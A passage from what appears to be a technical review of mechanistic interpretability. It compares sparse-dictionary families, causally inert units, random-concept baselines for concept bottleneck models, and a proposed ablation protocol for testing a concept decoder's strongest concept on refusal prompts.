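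The difference between the families could come from the subject models rather than the dictionaries. The paper's abstract presents it as a comparison on the same base model, but Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models. The subject model clearly has some effect, because with GemmaScope dictionaries the share of words that kept their rank was 71% on one Gemma model and 91% on another.

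Two comparisons within Gemma models hold the subject model fixed, but they gave opposite results. In the first, Cho and colleagues paired 627 units that represented the same word in a BatchTopK dictionary and a GemmaScope dictionary, which uses JumpReLU. Removing the BatchTopK unit lowered the word's rank by more places, 278 on average compared with 196, although the share of words that kept their rank was about the same. In the second, they compared top-k and JumpReLU dictionaries of equal size for the same layer. Removing the JumpReLU units lowered the rank more, by 311 places compared with 200. The selection rule alone therefore cannot explain both results.

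The researchers suspect differences in the training recipe, such as the training text, the scaling of decoder directions, or the conversion of LlamaScope dictionaries from top-k to JumpReLU after training. Testing this would require training a dictionary on Gemma with the LlamaScope recipe, or on Llama with the GemmaScope recipe.

The effect of removing an individual unit can depend heavily on the dictionary. Both dictionaries for layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B have a unit for "al", as in "et al.". Removing it lowered the logit by 0.38 in GemmaScope and by 2.72 in the BatchTopK dictionary. The activation vector is the same in both cases, so the two removals take out different amounts, or different mixtures, of what the model represents.

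For top-k dictionaries, the value of k matters too. Cho and colleagues tested four on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B:

| k | Mean logit change when removing a single-token unit |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 |
| 50 | −0.094 |
| 75 | −0.060 |
| 100 | −0.036 |

In top-k dictionaries, the average unit is more important when k is small, possibly because each selected unit has to carry more of the signal when fewer are active. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend, with an average drop of about 0.04 whether 14 or 95 units were active. Across individual top-k units, however, the correlation between k and the effect was only 0.08, so a small k does not indicate which units matter.

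### Matching a true direction without firing

A concept can also be absent from the list even when a dictionary unit has almost exactly the right direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a small artificial network that compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained top-k dictionaries of 128 units on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the unit with the most similar decoder direction.

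For each match, Bal presented inputs that contained only that feature, set the unit's value to zero and measured the change in the network's output. Seventeen of the 22 matched units in a dictionary with k = 13 did not fire on any of the 500 inputs that contained their feature, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Bal calls such units causally inert.

The paper's abstract says that up to 77% of features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90 were inert. The 77% is 17 out of 22, but those 22 were only the best available matches, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 as having passed the threshold. In a second run, with stricter control over sources of randomness, 18 features passed the threshold and three of their units were inert. In a better dictionary, with k = 4, all 22 passed and two units were inert. These figures are more meaningful, but they come from one training run per dictionary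 and are unstable. With k = 13, about 11% of features passed in the earlier experiments and 82% in the second run.

The inert units in the second run all had the same cause. The network had stored some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did, and the dictionary had learned one unit for each pair. One unit fired on every input that contained feature 1. It was also the best match for feature 8, which pointed in the opposite direction, with an absolute similarity of 0.9997. But feature 8 gave the unit a negative score, which the encoder set to zero. Keeping the sign would have shown these mismatches, because the similarity would have been close to −1.

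Forcing the unit to a negative value raised feature 8 in the output, with little effect on other features. The direction could therefore be used to change feature 8, even though the unit's activity could not show whether feature 8 was present. Bal concludes that monitoring a concept and steering it require separate tests. As with absorption, a concept missing from the list may still be present in the activations.

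The unit at the top of a list has fired, so it cannot be inert in this sense, but its effect may not be specific to its concept. Bal ran a similar test on a published GPT-2 Small dictionary with 83 hand-written concepts. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a matching unit, and one of these units never fired. Across the seven, removing the unit typically affected words related to its own concept only 1.6 times as much as words related to the other concepts. The comparable ratio in the artificial network's better dictionary was 134. Seven units are too few for a firm estimate, and the concept directions were approximations from sixteen prompts each. One unit was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, although many of these matches were weak.

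### Random concepts that predict well

A concept decoder's accurate answers may not show that its concepts are meaningful. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in image classifiers that compute concept scores from a fixed network's activations. A second classifier then learns to predict the label from those scores alone. The paper replaced the concept directions with random ones, which stand for nothing, and trained the second classifier as usual.

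On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions. Systems with meaningful concepts performed only slightly better than systems with the same number of random ones.

The random scores work because they can preserve the information in the activation vector. Suppose the vector is (3, 2) and the two "concepts" are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 5 and 1. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 2, so a classifier can recover the original vector exactly even though neither score has a meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations lie in a flat space of m dimensions, m or more random directions are almost always enough to recover them. The second classifier can then make the same predictions as the original network.

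A second experiment shows that a trained classifier can also compensate for wrong concepts. Each image contained one object with a shape, a colour and a texture. When the researchers learned the concept directions from pictures that looked very different from these, the concept scores were right only 77% of the time. The trained classifier still identified every object, but accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule that used the concepts as given. With concept labels from an automatic object detector, the trained classifier again reached about 100%, while the fixed rule reached 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

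The decoder in a PCD is trained, like the image classifiers, but is far more flexible. It could learn to produce correct answers from a unit whose description is wrong. However, the image classifiers received every concept score, while the PCD's decoder receives only sixteen values per token. Sixteen random directions cannot preserve a general vector of 4,096 numbers, although which sixteen are selected also carries information. The image results therefore do not show how well a PCD with random concepts would perform.

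An experimenter could test whether the choice of encoder matters for accuracy by freezing a random encoder with k = 16, training only the decoder, and comparing its answers with those of the normal system. The closest existing comparison used a frozen SAE encoder, and the decoder answered poorly, which suggests that the choice does matter. The result also shows that interpretable concepts are not enough for good answers. A system that answers well may still have concepts that people can't interpret.

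### A test for the strongest concept

A convincing test has to compare the strongest concept with other concepts and give possible replacements a chance to act. For a PCD, the experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the output and the smallest change that would matter before seeing any results. In the refusal case, the output could be the log-probability of an answer about liability minus that of an answer about the user's safety.
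2. Rank the active concepts by value, by the length of their contribution to the decoder's input, and by the first-order estimate. If different concepts lead these rankings, test all of them.
3. Delete the strongest concept after selection, at every token where it appears, and measure the change. Do the same separately for the second-ranked concept and for a matched active one.
4. Repeat these deletions before selection, so that the next concept in line can take the free place.
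5. Identify likely substitutes and delete them with and without the strongest concept.

If removing the second-ranked concept has the same effect as removing the first, the top position is not informative. A matched control concept should have a contribution of similar length to the first concept's and be active about as often, as in the control sets that Hoang and colleagues used. An exact match may not exist, because no other concept on the list is as strong as the first. As an additional control, the experimenter can then subtract from the decoder's input a random vector of the same length as the first concept's contribution. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a related design for sets of SAE units, removing equal numbers of units chosen by a probe, by gradient and at random.

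Deleting the concept at only one token could make it look unimportant, because a model can find the same information at several tokens, each with its own active units. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as one reason for steering units up and down instead of ablating them. Steering avoids this problem but, like adding a unit where it is absent, cannot show that the concept is necessary.

Likely substitutes for the strongest concept include any concept that entered the list when the strongest was masked, concepts with similar columns in M, and concepts whose removal has a larger effect once the strongest is gone. Suppose removing the strongest concept alone lowers the output by 0.1, removing only its substitutes lowers it by 0.2, and removing the strongest concept and its substitutes together lowers it by 2.5. If removing the substitutes together with the matched concept lowers the output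 by only 0.3, general damage cannot explain the drop of 2.5.

In the following table, a large drop is one that exceeds both the chosen minimum and the drop for the matched concept.

| Result for the strongest concept | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Large drop before and after selection | The decoder's answer needs this concept, and the promoted one cannot replace it |
| Large drop only after selection | The answer needs what the concept carries, but a promoted concept can supply it |
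| Large drop only when the substitutes are also gone | The answer needs the shared signal but not this particular concept |
| No large drop in any condition | The answer does not depend on the concept, or an unidentified substitute remains |

The number of prompts limits how much a negative result can show. If deleting the concept changes none of 50 answers, the true share of answers it changes could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A continuous output such as the difference in log-probability can reveal smaller effects. The experimenter should also run the test on harmless prompts where the same concept is strong, to see whether its effect is specific to refusals.

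Testing whether Llama itself depends on the concept requires a different intervention, and a PCD does not supply an obvious direction to remove. The columns of M are directions in the decoder's input, not in the Llama layer that the encoder takes as input. The encoder rows are directions in that layer, so an experimenter could remove the component of Llama's activation vector along the legal concept's row. But the row only detects the concept, and Llama's later layers may use a different direction. If the result is negative, the experimenter would therefore need to repeat the test with a direction estimated from Llama's own activations, such as the average difference between matched prompts with and without legal content. Both tests should measure how likely Llama is to refuse rather than comply.
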